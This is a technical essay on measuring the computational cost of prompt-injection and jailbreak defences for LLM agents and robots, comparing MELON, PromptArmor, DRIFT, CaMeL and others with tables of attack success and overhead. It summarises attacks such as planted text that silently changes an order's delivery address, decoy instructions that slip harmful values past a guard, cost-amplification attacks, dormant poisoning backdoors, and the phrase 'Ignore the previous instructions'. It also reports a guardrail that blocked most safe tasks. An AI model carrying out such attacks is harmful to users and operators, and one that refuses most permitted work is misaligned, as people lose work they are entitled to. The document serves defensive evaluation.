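Calls are the easiest unit to count, but they vary a lot in length. *The Price of Safety* tested two defences for an agent's long-term memory, both using the same model. The first, which checks each turn of a conversation before the agent stores anything from it, made 2,250 calls. The second, which checks every memory the agent retrieves, made 7,650, or 3.4 times as many. Its calls were shorter, so it added only twice as many tokens (3.0% of the agent's own, compared with 1.5%).

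The models being called also differ in size. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) counts 18 defences that rely heavily on another LLM and five that add a small trained model. A call to one of these small models might need a thousandth of the computation of a call to an LLM.

The count also depends on which models' calls are included. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for finding jailbreaks and sets its budget at 10,000 generations by the attacking model. The method normally tries each proposed prompt five times on a second model and has a judge model assess every response, which would add 100,000 calls outside the budget.

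Counting tokens accounts for the length of the text, and companies that host models usually report token counts for each call. But different models divide text into tokens differently, and a token takes much less computation to process on a small model than on a large one. Counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, accounts for model size. A language model needs roughly two of them per parameter for each token, plus some that depend on the length of the context. A guard with 8 billion parameters therefore does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as a main model with 80 billion. Nobody outside the company can calculate the number of operations for a closed model whose size is secret.

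### Time, memory and energy

Running time does not always rise in proportion to the amount of computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make models slow or expensive to run. One of these, Groundswell, fills a picture with phantom objects. It raised the number of candidate objects that a detector had to sort from 101 to about 19,000, a 188-fold increase, but the detector's total time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues note that time can depend on moving data through memory, starting calculations on the processor, or batching, rather than on the number of operations.

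Latency also depends on whether calls run one after another. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of three seconds each, and a guard needs one second to check each step. If the agent waits for each check, the task takes 80 seconds instead of 60, an overhead ratio of 1.33. If the guard checks each tool result while the agent is working out its next action, the number of tokens stays the same but the wait almost disappears. The agent must still hold that action until the guard has finished.

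Running calls in parallel usually takes more memory or more machines. Unlike with the other units, a small increase in memory use costs nothing until the defence no longer fits on the machine and the operator has to buy a bigger one. In Wang and colleagues' *MetaPI* tests, some runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ran out of memory, which nobody could have predicted from a token count.

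Batching makes latency harder to reproduce. A server that processes several users' requests together gets more work out of its hardware, but a single request may wait longer. The same guard might therefore look slower on a busy machine than on an idle one, and might use less hardware time per request in a large batch than when it handles one request alone. *The Price of Safety* does not report latency, on the grounds that rate limits on hosted models inflate it. A benchmark that reports latency should state the batch size, the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. Gu and colleagues also recommend giving the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, since an average can hide a few very long waits.

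Energy is a good measure of the total load on a machine, but only people who can meter the machine can use it. Zhang and colleagues found that energy and latency rose with the number of output tokens, while long prompts and repeated safety checks mainly added input tokens.

### Money

Operators budget in money, and it combines tokens of different kinds and models of different sizes in one figure, but that figure depends on who sets the prices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of defences for agents that operate a computer through its screen, prices calls to hosted models at the companies' rates but leaves out the agent's main model, which ran on the researchers' own machine. The undefended agent therefore has a listed cost of $0.00, although it read 1,797,736 tokens and wrote 13,120. Because that baseline is zero, the defences have no overhead ratio in money. Gu and colleagues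 advise reporting the absolute change when a baseline is zero, so the study's dollar costs for each defence are still useful. A benchmark would do better to price the local model too, for example at the rent of a suitable machine for the time the model runs.

The other reason *The Price of Safety* reports tokens is that prices change. FrontierMath Erdős had the same problem when its software used the wrong rates for GPT-6 Astra. Organisers can recalculate the cost after a price change only if they have kept the token counts.

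### The cost of an agent run

The differences between units are largest for agents, because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose it starts with a context of c tokens, which includes its instructions and the user's request, and each step adds d tokens of actions and tool results. It reads c tokens at the first step, c + d at the second and c + 2d at the third. Over T steps, the total is:

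tokens read = Tc + dT(T − 1)/2

With 20 steps, a starting context of 2,000 tokens and 500 new tokens per step, the agent reads 40,000 + 95,000 = 135,000 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it makes up most of the total in long tasks.

A guard added to this agent has to read its 1,000-token policy at every call. If it also reads the whole history before each step, it reads everything the agent reads plus 20 copies of the policy, or 155,000 tokens. The overhead ratio is (135,000 + 155,000) / 135,000 = 2.15. If the guard instead reads only the policy and the 500 new tokens after each step, it adds 20 × 1,500 = 30,000 tokens, for a ratio of 1.22.

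The second guard uses fewer tokens than the first but can still cost more money. Suppose the first guard runs on a small model whose tokens cost a tenth as much as the agent's, while the second needs the same model as the agent. The first guard then adds the equivalent of 15,500 agent tokens, which makes its ratio in money 1.11, while the second guard's ratio is still 1.22. If the small model has a tenth as many parameters, counting floating-point operations gives about the same result as counting money.

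The number of steps also affects the ratios:

| Steps | Tokens the agent reads | Whole-history guard, ratio in tokens | Whole-history guard, ratio in money | Newest-tokens guard, ratio in tokens or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.33 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 135,000 | 2.15 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 712,500 | 2.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The whole-history guard always at least doubles the number of tokens. The newest-tokens guard uses less computation relative to the agent as tasks get longer, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of steps while the agent's grows faster. The two guards cost the same amount of money at 49 steps, and the newest-tokens guard costs less in longer tasks.

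Under the proposed rulebook's example thresholds, the light track ends at a ratio of 1.25. At all three task lengths, the whole-history guard is in the medium track if computation is counted in tokens and in the light track if it is counted in money. The newest-tokens guard is in the medium track if the benchmark uses five-step tasks, but in the light track if the tasks have 20 steps or more. A threshold therefore means little unless the organisers also fix the unit, the prices and the mix of task lengths.

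### Cached and generated tokens

The calculation so far counts the agent's history at full price every time the agent rereads it. But a server can keep the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. Companies that offer this prompt caching generally charge less for the reused part.

Suppose reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them is free. In the 20-step run, the agent reads only 11,500 tokens for the first time. The other 123,500 cost as much as 12,350 new ones, so the total falls from 135,000 tokens to the equivalent of 23,850. The newest-tokens guard can reuse its policy but has to read each new tool result at full price, so its cost falls only from 30,000 to 12,900. The guard's cost falls proportionally less than the agent's, so its overhead ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.54, which moves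 it into the medium track.

Small details of the prompt can change the ratio a lot. If the whole-history guard uses the agent's model and puts its policy first, followed by the growing history, its ratio with caching is 2.12. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the prompt, the beginning changes at every step, so the server can't reuse anything and has to process all 155,000 tokens in full. The ratio is then 7.5. Organisers should state whether caching was on, and measure the base system and the defence with the same setting.

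Generated tokens need separate treatment too. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together, but has to write its answer one token at a time, with a pass through its parameters for each. Writing therefore takes longer and usually costs more, even though the arithmetic per token is about the same. Organisers can allow for this by giving output tokens a higher weight:

weighted tokens = input tokens + w × output tokens

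Suppose the agent writes 100 of the 500 new tokens at each step, and the newest-tokens guard writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. Without caching, the guard's ratio is 1.248 if the weight w is 1 and 1.30 if w is 3. That difference moves the guard from the light track to the medium one, and the organisers might have chosen w without much thought.

Weighting output tokens more heavily than input tokens matters most for defences that make models write more. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that CaMeL and another design, Fides, increased output by a much larger proportion than input. In CaMeL, one model must write a long plan in advance that covers the situations the agent may meet on the screen. That model produced about three times as many output tokens as all the calls that read the screen combined. Counting all tokens equally would understate the computation both designs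 use.

Money, calculated from a frozen price list, is probably the best unit for assigning defences to tracks. The organisers would publish prices for input, cached input and output tokens on every permitted model, and keep them fixed until the next annual review of the thresholds. The total reflects model size and the difference between reading and writing, and anyone with the logs can check it. List prices don't measure computation exactly, because they can include a company's profit margin or a temporary discount, but every entrant faces the same list. If the organisers also publish the token counts, readers can redo the calculation with other prices. Latency needs its own column because readers can't work it out from a price.

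### Which calls belong in the bill

Researchers who use the same unit can still get different totals if they count different model calls. *MetaPI* counts the tokens of both the agent and the defence. *AttriGuard* counts only the tokens of the agent that carries out the user's task, so calls to a separate helper model are included in its latency figures but not its token figures. By that count, a defence that leaves all its checking to a second model could appear to add no tokens.

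*The Price of Safety* has a good way to avoid this. Every model call passes through a program that records it and labels it as the agent's own work, the defence's work or the work of the judge that marks the answers. The study then calculates:

token overhead = defence tokens / tokens used by the undefended agent

The marking isn't part of the defence, so the formula excludes it. The denominator always comes from the undefended runs, so random changes in how much the agent writes don't affect the result. On ordinary conversations, a fixed-phrase filter and a check on each message's source added nothing to the measured computation, since neither calls a model. The study's four defences together added 4.5%.

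This formula leaves out any change that the defence causes in the agent's own work. *AgentSys* (2026) describes an agent that gives each tool's output to an isolated worker and has a validator check certain commands. If a check fails, the system cleans the text and restarts the step. Some of the extra tokens in a restart are ordinary agent work that would not have been needed without the defence. The overhead ratio includes them because it compares total computation with and without the defence. Organisers who report both figures can show how much of the overhead comes from the defence's own calls.

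Computation is harder to count when a defence keeps learning. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a library of security policies. After each task, a judge model reads the full record. If the agent did something harmful, another model call writes policies intended to prevent it. On later tasks, the agent's prompt includes the most relevant policies.

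Le and colleagues compared the token use of several defences on 286 coding tasks. Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent, which added a model call around every tool interaction, used roughly four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Self-Evolving Defense used fewer tokens than the undefended agent because its policies led the agent to refuse harmful tasks early instead of completing them. The comparison leaves out another defence, DRIFT, because the researchers had no record of its individual calls.

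The comparison counts only the calls made while the agent was working. It leaves out the judge's 1,424 calls, one for each task completed in the learning period. It also leaves out the work of writing policies after the 96 tasks that the judge considered harmful, which produced 23 policies in the end. Le and colleagues say that they excluded this work, and estimate it at about one extra reading of the full record per task.

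How much that adds depends on the length of the task. In the 20-step example, the full record is 12,000 tokens long, or about 9% of the 135,000 that the agent reads. In a five-step task it is 4,500 tokens, or 30% of the agent's 15,000. The omission could therefore be minor in long tasks but substantial in short ones. The saving from early refusals depends on how many tasks are harmful. An operator with almost entirely ordinary traffic would save little and would still spend computation on the policies in the prompt.

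The operator can stop the learning and freeze the library. In one test with an attacker that adapted over several turns, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23.4% without the defence, 13.4% with a library frozen after 100 attack goals, and 9.4% when the library kept growing. A benchmark should treat the frozen and growing versions as two entries, because the frozen one needs only one-off computation, while the growing one needs a judge call after every task.

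### Costs that developers pay once

To compare a one-off cost with a running cost, organisers can spread it over a stated number of queries:

cost per query = running cost per query + one-off cost / number of queries

An attacker can publish a model that looks safe but becomes harmful when somebody fine-tunes it on harmless data. LookAhead, a defence proposed by Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, runs during this fine-tuning. Before each update, it estimates whether the update would weaken the model's safe behaviour on a small set of test prompts, and adjusts the update if so. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% with LookAhead.

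With LookAhead, each training step took 3.16 seconds on one RTX 6000 Ada workstation graphics card. At that speed, the 2,000 steps that the researchers used for language models would take about an hour and three-quarters. The fastest of the four other defences they timed took 2.71 seconds per step, which would make the same run 15 minutes shorter. LookAhead's peak memory was 32.6 GB, while two of the others used 23.7 GB and might just fit on a common 24 GB card. The researchers' comparison does not include a time for fine-tuning without a defence, so it cannot be used to work out how much time LookAhead added.

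Suppose the card costs $1 an hour and we charge the whole $1.76 to the defence. That is about 0.18 cents per query over 1,000 queries, and negligible over a million. A guard that adds 2,000 tokens to every query, at $1 per million tokens, costs 0.2 cents per query, so the one-off defence would be cheaper after 880 queries. These two defences stop different attacks, so an operator might need both, but the same calculation works for any two defences that stop the same attacks.

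Spreading a defence's one-off computation over its queries gives a figure that depends on how many queries the model serves. A large company may run a model for billions of queries, while a research group may replace it after a few thousand. Organisers should report the one-off computation separately and show the computation per query at two or three query volumes.

They should also say how many attempts the figure for one-off computation covers. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) proposes a defence for models that anyone can download. The defence edits a few of the model's parameters to mislead people who try to find and remove the part that makes it refuse harmful requests. One run takes about two minutes on a single A100, a data-centre processor, and the edited model needs no more computation to use. Muhamed and colleagues report that this is 30 to 450 times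 less computation than defences that retrain the model need, but they compare only one configuration of each. The method also needs a search for good settings, which differ between models. A search that tried 50 configurations would take an hour and 40 minutes. Retraining needs such a search too, so the method may still use less computation overall. But an operator who has to repeat the search for each new model should know how much computation it takes in total.

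### Cost under attack

Most of an operator's traffic is harmless, so organisers should measure the main overhead figure on ordinary tasks. They also need to measure computation under attack, because an attack can change how much both the defence and the base system use.

*AttriGuard* gives an example of the second problem. The defence replays parts of the agent's run to find out whether a tool call came from the user's request or from retrieved text, so it should use about twice as many tokens. With Llama as the agent, it used 45,400 input tokens, compared with 22,800 without the defence. With Gemini, the defended agent wrote slightly fewer tokens than the undefended one, 771 compared with 811. The defence's overhead looked small partly because the undefended Gemini agent fell for the attack more often and used extra tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions.

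The overhead ratio can also fall while a defence's token use rises. *Think Twice Before You Act* reports that Tool-Guard used 1.22 million tokens on AgentDojo without an attack and 2.24 million with one, an increase of 84%. Yet its ratio to the undefended agent fell from 1.45 to 1.39, because the undefended agent's use nearly doubled. If both runs covered the same tasks, dividing 2.24 million by the undefended agent's tokens without an attack gives about 2.7. Organisers can report this figure next to the usual ratio, since it is more useful to somebody who has to plan for an attack.

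Some attackers set out to increase the cost. Gu and colleagues describe prompts and planted documents that make a model write an extremely long answer, or reason for tens of thousands of tokens about a harmless-looking question. They measure the effect with an amplification factor:

amplification factor = cost of the attacked input / median cost of comparable ordinary inputs

The ordinary inputs must be similar in kind and length to the attacked inputs and run on the same model and hardware. Researchers must also choose them before seeing the attack's results. If they picked ordinary inputs that produced answers as long as those under attack, the numerator and denominator would both be high, and the attack would appear harmless.

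A defence can give such an attacker another target. Suppose the whole-history guard runs only when a tiny classifier finds something suspicious. On ordinary tasks this happens at one step in 20, so the guard adds about 7,750 tokens on average and the ratio is 1.06. An attacker who fills a web page with suspicious-looking phrases can trigger the guard at every step, which raises the ratio to 2.15 even if the attack never gets past the guard. AgentSys might be vulnerable to a similar attack, since it cleans the text and starts again when a check fails.

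It isn't certain how practical attacks on cost are. Gu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of four attacks on object detectors, in which the attacks failed on other versions or sizes of the detector they were made for. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of objects detected. An attacker who only has to trigger a guard may have an easier task, but that needs testing.

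A cap can limit a defence's computation if it applies to the right quantity. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. A guard that may write only one word can still read a history of 100,000 tokens, so the useful limit is on how much it reads or how often it runs. Organisers should report the defence's maximum computation per task as well as the average.

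Organisers also need to measure ASR and clean utility again once a defence has reached its limit. If the agent then continues without the guard, an attacker can use up the allowance first and plant the real instruction afterwards. If the agent stops, the attacker can prevent it from doing any work. *The Price of Safety* ended the whole run when a call to one of its defences kept failing, so that nothing passed unchecked. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but an operator may prefer a slower agent to one that anybody can shut down with a web page.

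## Whether defences that call a large model at every step need their own track

Per-step defences can easily double an agent's computation, so organisers might give them their own track rather than have them compete with defences that only add a sentence to the prompt. That track would be fair only if the defences in it needed roughly the same amount of computation, and four well-known defences against prompt injection suggest that they don't.

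### When four defences call a model

MELON runs the agent's model twice at each step, once with the user's task masked, and looks for tool calls that the two runs share. For the masked run, it merges all the tool results so far into a single document. It stores every tool call from the masked runs, because the real agent may do part of the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, then compares the real calls with the stored ones. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the run. It ignores the rest of the agent's response. When the developers compared whole responses instead, ASR in one test rose from 0.95% to 17.33%. *MELON* estimates that the defence doubles the number of model calls, but the two runs can take place in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer.

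*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary LLM with a carefully written prompt as a separate guard. Whenever a tool returns something, the guard checks the result for a planted instruction. If it finds one, it quotes the instruction, and a program deletes that passage from the result, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent then continues with the cleaned text. The guard can't be very small. A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean tool results, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.71% of contaminated ones. A model with 32 billion parameters made almost no mistakes.

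*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between three components. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner lists the tools the user's request should require, in order, with a checklist of values for each. A validator then compares every proposed call with the plan. Unplanned calls that only read data can go ahead, but if an unplanned call would change data or contact somebody, the validator uses a model to check whether it fits the request. The third component, the isolator, is a model that reads every tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the request.

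Li and colleagues added the planner, validator and isolator one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The planner alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 30.67% to 2.14%, but it reduced clean utility from 63.55% to 43.22%. Adding the validator raised utility to 58.48% and ASR to 5.41%. Adding the isolator then lowered ASR to 1.35%. The single planning call at the start therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the later calls mainly recovered utility lost because the plan was too rigid.

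CaMeL replaces the agent's usual loop. One model reads only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, which calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the amount on a bill, it calls a second model, which isn't given the user's task, to extract the fact. If the program fails, the interpreter removes any untrusted text from the error message and sends the rest to the first model, which tries again. An instruction planted in untrusted text can still corrupt a value, but it can't easily add a step to the program.

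| Defence | Model calls before the first action | Model calls during the task |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | None | A second run of the agent's model at every step, plus embeddings |
| PromptArmor | None | One guard call per tool result |
| DRIFT | A plan, a checklist and a classification of the tools | One isolator call per tool result, and one validator call for each risky call outside the plan |
| CaMeL | A program for the whole task | One call for each piece of text the program needs to interpret, and another attempt at the program after an error |

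In a task with 20 tool results, PromptArmor makes 20 extra calls. CaMeL could finish the same task with one call to write the program and half a dozen to interpret text, fewer calls than the undefended agent makes. A track for defences that call a model at every step would have to include PromptArmor and could exclude CaMeL, although CaMeL uses far more tokens in every comparison described below.

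### The attacks in MetaPI

The fullest comparison of these four defences comes from MetaPI, which Wang and colleagues built to turn tests of ordinary agent work into tests of indirect prompt injection. They started with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks. In AppWorld, a personal assistant operates nine consumer apps. In VitaBench, a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and places orders. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works by typing commands into a terminal.

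For each task, MetaPI has an LLM search a record of the agent's normal run for text that an outsider could have written. The LLM then proposes a goal that the outsider has no right to pursue. A job applicant is allowed to describe their own skills in a CV, so a false claim to be a security expert doesn't count as an attack. A CV that tells the agent to hire the applicant does count. After quality checks, 183 attacks on 107 tasks remained. In 104 of these attacks, the attacker wants to alter an action the agent would take anyway, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. In the other 79, the attacker wants an additional action, such as sending out a password.

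An attacking model writes the text to plant, sees how the agent responds, and revises the text for up to 12 rounds. In one successful attack, a customer orders rice noodles to the hospital department where they work. The merchant's product name includes a fake notice that the department has moved. The agent sends the food to the attacker's address, even after the customer questions it.

The attacking model can receive a description of the defence and adapt to it. However, the published case studies test one defence after another against the same planted text, so some defences may not have faced attacks written for them.

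### Results for eight defences

Wang and colleagues ran seven of the eight defences on the same agent, which used the model deepseek-v4-flash. Two of these only change the text the agent reads. Sandwiching repeats the user's task before and after every tool result. Spotlighting puts each result between random markers and tells the agent that anything between them is data. DataSentinel also uses a detector model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers trained to be easily distracted. It instructs the detector to repeat a fixed string and ignore the tool result, and removes the result if the detector fails.

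Each cell gives ASR, clean utility and the overhead ratio in tokens.

| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% / 82.5% / 1.00 | 45.9% / 96.0% / 1.00 | 44.4% / 82.2% / 1.00 |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% / 77.1% / 1.04 | 43.5% / 92.5% / 1.06 | 28.9% / 73.3% / 1.05 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% / 80.4% / 1.09 | 20.0% / 92.6% / 1.14 | 37.8% / 77.8% / 1.12 |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% / 73.6% / 1.13 | 24.7% / 88.8% / 1.22 | 22.2% / 68.9% / 1.09 |
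| PromptArmor | 35.4% / 78.0% / 1.19 | 43.5% / 90.5% / 1.11 | 35.6% / 82.2% / 1.17 |
| MELON | 35.4% / 65.1% / 1.67 | 25.9% / 88.5% / 1.66 | 26.7% / 66.7% / 1.73 |
| DRIFT | 22.9% / 70.5% / 1.82 | 18.8% / 83.7% / 1.41 | 8.9% / 68.9% / 1.53 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 33.7% / 2.31 | Incompatible | 0.0% / 0.0% / 2.28 |

The eighth defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a small Llama model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in outside data. It had an ASR of 2.1% on AppWorld and 11.8% on VitaBench, but its clean utility was only 22.9% and 13.6%. It ran out of memory on Terminal-Bench and has no token ratio. Wang and colleagues did not test the Llama model without this training, so nobody can tell how much the defence contributed to its ASR or utility. It therefore can't be ranked against defences that all protect the DeepSeek agent.

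PromptArmor's ratio is low because its guard reads each tool result once, while the agent rereads its growing history at every step. MELON's ratio is higher because its masked run also rereads all the earlier tool results, but it is still below the factor of two that MELON's developers estimated. This may be because the masked run leaves out the agent's instructions and the user's task, and because false alarms end some runs early. Neither defence comes near the fourfold token use of the per-step guards in the coding tests described earlier, so a per-step defence's token use can be low or high depending on what it reads.

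### Two bands on AppWorld

Suppose organisers divide these defences at a token ratio of 1.25 and rank each band by attack success rate (ASR). The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, calculated from the number of successful attacks.

| Band | Rank | Defence | Successful attacks, out of 48 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.25 | 1 | Sandwiching | 10 | 20.8% | 12–34% |
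| Up to 1.25 | 2 | Spotlighting | 12 | 25.0% | 15–39% |
| Up to 1.25 | 3 | PromptArmor | 17 | 35.4% | 23–50% |
| Up to 1.25 | 4 | DataSentinel | 20 | 41.7% | 29–56% |
| Above 1.25 | 1 | CaMeL | 0 | 0.0% | 0–7% |
| Above 1.25 | 2 | DRIFT | 11 | 22.9% | 13–37% |
| Above 1.25 | 3 | MELON | 17 | 35.4% | 23–50% |

The threshold works well here because no defence has a ratio between 1.22 and 1.41 on any of the three benchmarks. Every defence therefore stays in the same band on all three, and organisers could move the threshold slightly without changing which defences fall in each band.

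But a reader who sees only the high-compute band will not learn that Sandwiching has a lower ASR, higher clean utility and a lower token ratio than both DRIFT and MELON. Spotlighting also beats MELON on all three measures, and PromptArmor has the same ASR as MELON but beats it on the other two. MELON ranks third of three in its own band, which seems respectable for a difficult category, but it would tie for fifth in a single list of all seven.

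A band with few entries makes this worse. CaMeL cannot run on VitaBench because it is incompatible with the simulated customer, so the costly band there contains only DRIFT and MELON. Without DRIFT, MELON would have won the band with an ASR of 25.9%, even though the cheaper Sandwiching and Spotlighting also beat it on every measure there. Printing the best cheaper result above the costly ranking, as the specimen rulebook proposes, would at least warn the reader.

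More seriously, the rulebook's minimum for clean utility would leave the high-computation track with no entries. A defence has to keep 95% of the base system's utility, which on AppWorld means at least 78.4%. CaMeL, DRIFT and MELON fall short on all three benchmarks. Few defences that use less computation pass either. Only Spotlighting does on AppWorld, Spotlighting and DataSentinel on VitaBench, and PromptArmor on Terminal-Bench. Organisers could lower the minimum to 85%, which would admit DRIFT on AppWorld and VitaBench but not on Terminal-Bench. They would then have to explain why an operator who pays for extra computation should also accept an agent that completes fewer tasks.

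### How far to trust the order

Sandwiching and DRIFT differ by one successful attack on AppWorld. By a standard sample-size calculation, organisers would need about 6,000 attacks per defence for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. Even the gap between Sandwiching and MELON, 10 successful attacks versus 17, could be chance. The intervals also treat the attacks as independent, although some share a task. Every result comes from a single run, and Wang and colleagues note that results vary between runs even with the models' randomness set to zero.

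The ranking of Sandwiching and DRIFT also depends on which attacks count. A defence can change how the agent does a task so that the agent never opens the message containing the planted text. Wang and colleagues count attacks that the agent never sees as failures in their main results and exclude them from a second set. There, DRIFT has an ASR of 26.8% on AppWorld and Sandwiching has 27.8%, so Sandwiching no longer beats DRIFT on all three measures. It still beats MELON, whose ASR rises to 44.7%.

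This choice matters most for CaMeL. Its agent reached the planted text in only 20 of the 48 attacks on AppWorld and in none of the 45 on Terminal-Bench. Even in those 20, a quirk in how Wang and colleagues connected CaMeL to the benchmark may have given the model the original text instead of the altered text. With no successes in 20 attempts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate extends to 16%. CaMeL also completed no tasks on Terminal-Bench, which makes its result there a weak test of security. Its design gives good reason to expect strong resistance, but the zeros in MetaPI add little evidence for it.

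Across the three benchmarks, 83 of 178 attacks succeeded without a defence, 51 with MELON, 46 with Spotlighting, 41 with Sandwiching and 31 with DRIFT. Sandwiching, which repeats the prompt, had a lower ASR than MELON on all three benchmarks, so the evidence that it does at least as well as MELON is reasonably consistent. The evidence that it matches DRIFT is weak. DRIFT let through only 4 of 45 attacks on Terminal-Bench, compared with 10 for Sandwiching, and on VitaBench it had the lowest ASR of the defences that protected the DeepSeek agent.

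Earlier measurements also contradict MetaPI on cost. Li and colleagues counted the tokens that several defences used on AgentDojo without an attack:

| Defence | Tokens, in millions | Overhead ratio | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 1.0 | 30.7% | 48.3% |
| Spotlighting | 0.88 | 1.1 | 41.8% | 41.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.37 | 2.9 | 1.4% | 50.9% |
| Repeated user prompt | 5.43 | 6.6 | 15.5% | 47.1% |
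| CaMeL | 6.09 | 7.4 | 0.0% | 35.4% |

The repeated prompt is similar to Sandwiching, yet it used more than twice as many tokens as DRIFT and did worse on the other two measures. These figures would put the prompt in the high-compute band. Repeating a request seems unlikely to multiply an agent's tokens by 6.6, unless the repetition made the agent take many more steps or the software counted something twice. The MetaPI ratios of 1.09 to 1.22 are more plausible. But a developer could cite either set, so organisers shouldn't use published figures to assign a defence to a track.

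### Why the extra calls did not help more

These defences look much stronger on AgentDojo than in MetaPI. Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor, with GPT-4.1 as the guard, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 54.53% to 0.00%. Against an attack that adapted to PromptArmor, the ASR was 0.34%. In MetaPI, PromptArmor's ASR was between 35.4% and 43.5%. MELON's average ASR on AgentDojo was 0.24% with GPT-4o.

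This is partly because the attacks try to change different things. AgentDojo's usual attacks contain obvious phrases like "Ignore the previous instructions", and they generally try to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request. Many of MetaPI's attacks only change a value in an action the user requested. The fake notice about the hospital department, for example, contains no obvious instruction, and the agent still has food delivered, as the customer asked.

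MELON's masked run doesn't include the user's request for food, so it may never try to place an order, leaving the defence nothing to compare with the real order. DRIFT prepares its checklist before the agent has read anything, so it can't check a value that the agent can only find during the task. PromptArmor's guard checks one tool result without the user's request. An attacker can plant a conspicuous instruction as a decoy, so that the guard deletes it and misses the harmful value elsewhere in the same text. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a defence is, since twenty calls that all miss the altered value are no better than one that does.

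MELON had reported a similar gap on AgentDojo. It examined 66 attacks that got past the defence, and in about 73% of them the attacker wanted the agent to say something, such as recommending an expensive purchase, rather than take an action. The defence compares only tool calls, so it could not detect these attacks.

### Guardrails that check every action of a robot

Delay matters more when an agent controls a machine. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on an LLM controlling a simulated household robot. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, such as to start a fire, and disguised the dangerous ones with five kinds of jailbreak. Their latency ratio is the overhead ratio in mean time per task, measured on the safe instructions. The harm rate in the table is the share of jailbroken instructions that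 led to the dangerous outcome in the simulator, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions.

| Guardrail | When it checks | Latency ratio | Guardrail's own time per task | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | – | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Once, before planning | Close to 1 | Under 1 second | 20.1% |
| MADRA | Once, before planning | 2.67 | 9.72 seconds | 13.4% |
| RoboGuard | After planning, and again if the robot has to replan | 2.77 | 7.59 seconds | 23.9% |
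| AgentSpec | Before every action | 1.03 | 0.00 seconds | 35.6% |
| RoboSafe | Before every action | 4.45 | 22.81 seconds | 5.8% |

AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check every action, but AgentSpec compares it with fixed rules and RoboSafe has an LLM reason about it. MADRA checks only the instruction, by having several LLM agents debate it before the robot acts. A track for guardrails that run before every action would put AgentSpec with RoboSafe and leave out MADRA, even though MADRA takes more than twice as long as AgentSpec. A threshold of 1.25 would sort all three sensibly.

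Checking every action can also lower a robot's control rate, which is how often it can choose a new action. If RoboSafe's overhead were spread evenly, a robot that normally acts once a second would act about once every four and a half seconds. That could be dangerous when the robot is carrying something hot past a child, though harmless when it is putting away dishes. Wang and colleagues note that delay may lower the control rate, but they did not measure the effect.

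RoboSafe has by far the lowest harm rate, but it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions. The robot completed only 11.33% of the safe tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail. Blocked tasks usually end early, so 4.45 may understate the delay on the tasks that RoboSafe allows. RoboSafe would easily win a separate track ranked by harm rate, even though few people would want a robot that completes so few safe tasks.

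When the tests were repeated with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboSafe's latency ratio rose to 20.40 and RoboGuard's to 15.05. MADRA's harm rate was 24.6%, compared with 17.7% for Llama Guard, so its debate no longer protected better than a single call to a small model. Llama Guard also had a lower harm rate and a shorter delay than RoboGuard, and it preserved more ordinary work than any other guardrail. As in MetaPI, a ranking of only the slow guardrails would omit these comparisons with Llama Guard.

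### The case for a separate track

A voice assistant has to answer quickly, and a company with a fixed budget may be unable to double its token use, so some defences are impractical for them. Their operators need to know how much time and how many tokens a defence adds, which they can't tell from the number of calls. A separate track would spare them from reading about defences they can't use, but it could also lead them to skip some they can. PromptArmor calls a model for every tool result and adds at most 19% to the tokens in MetaPI, so a company that ruled out all per-step defences would exclude it needlessly.

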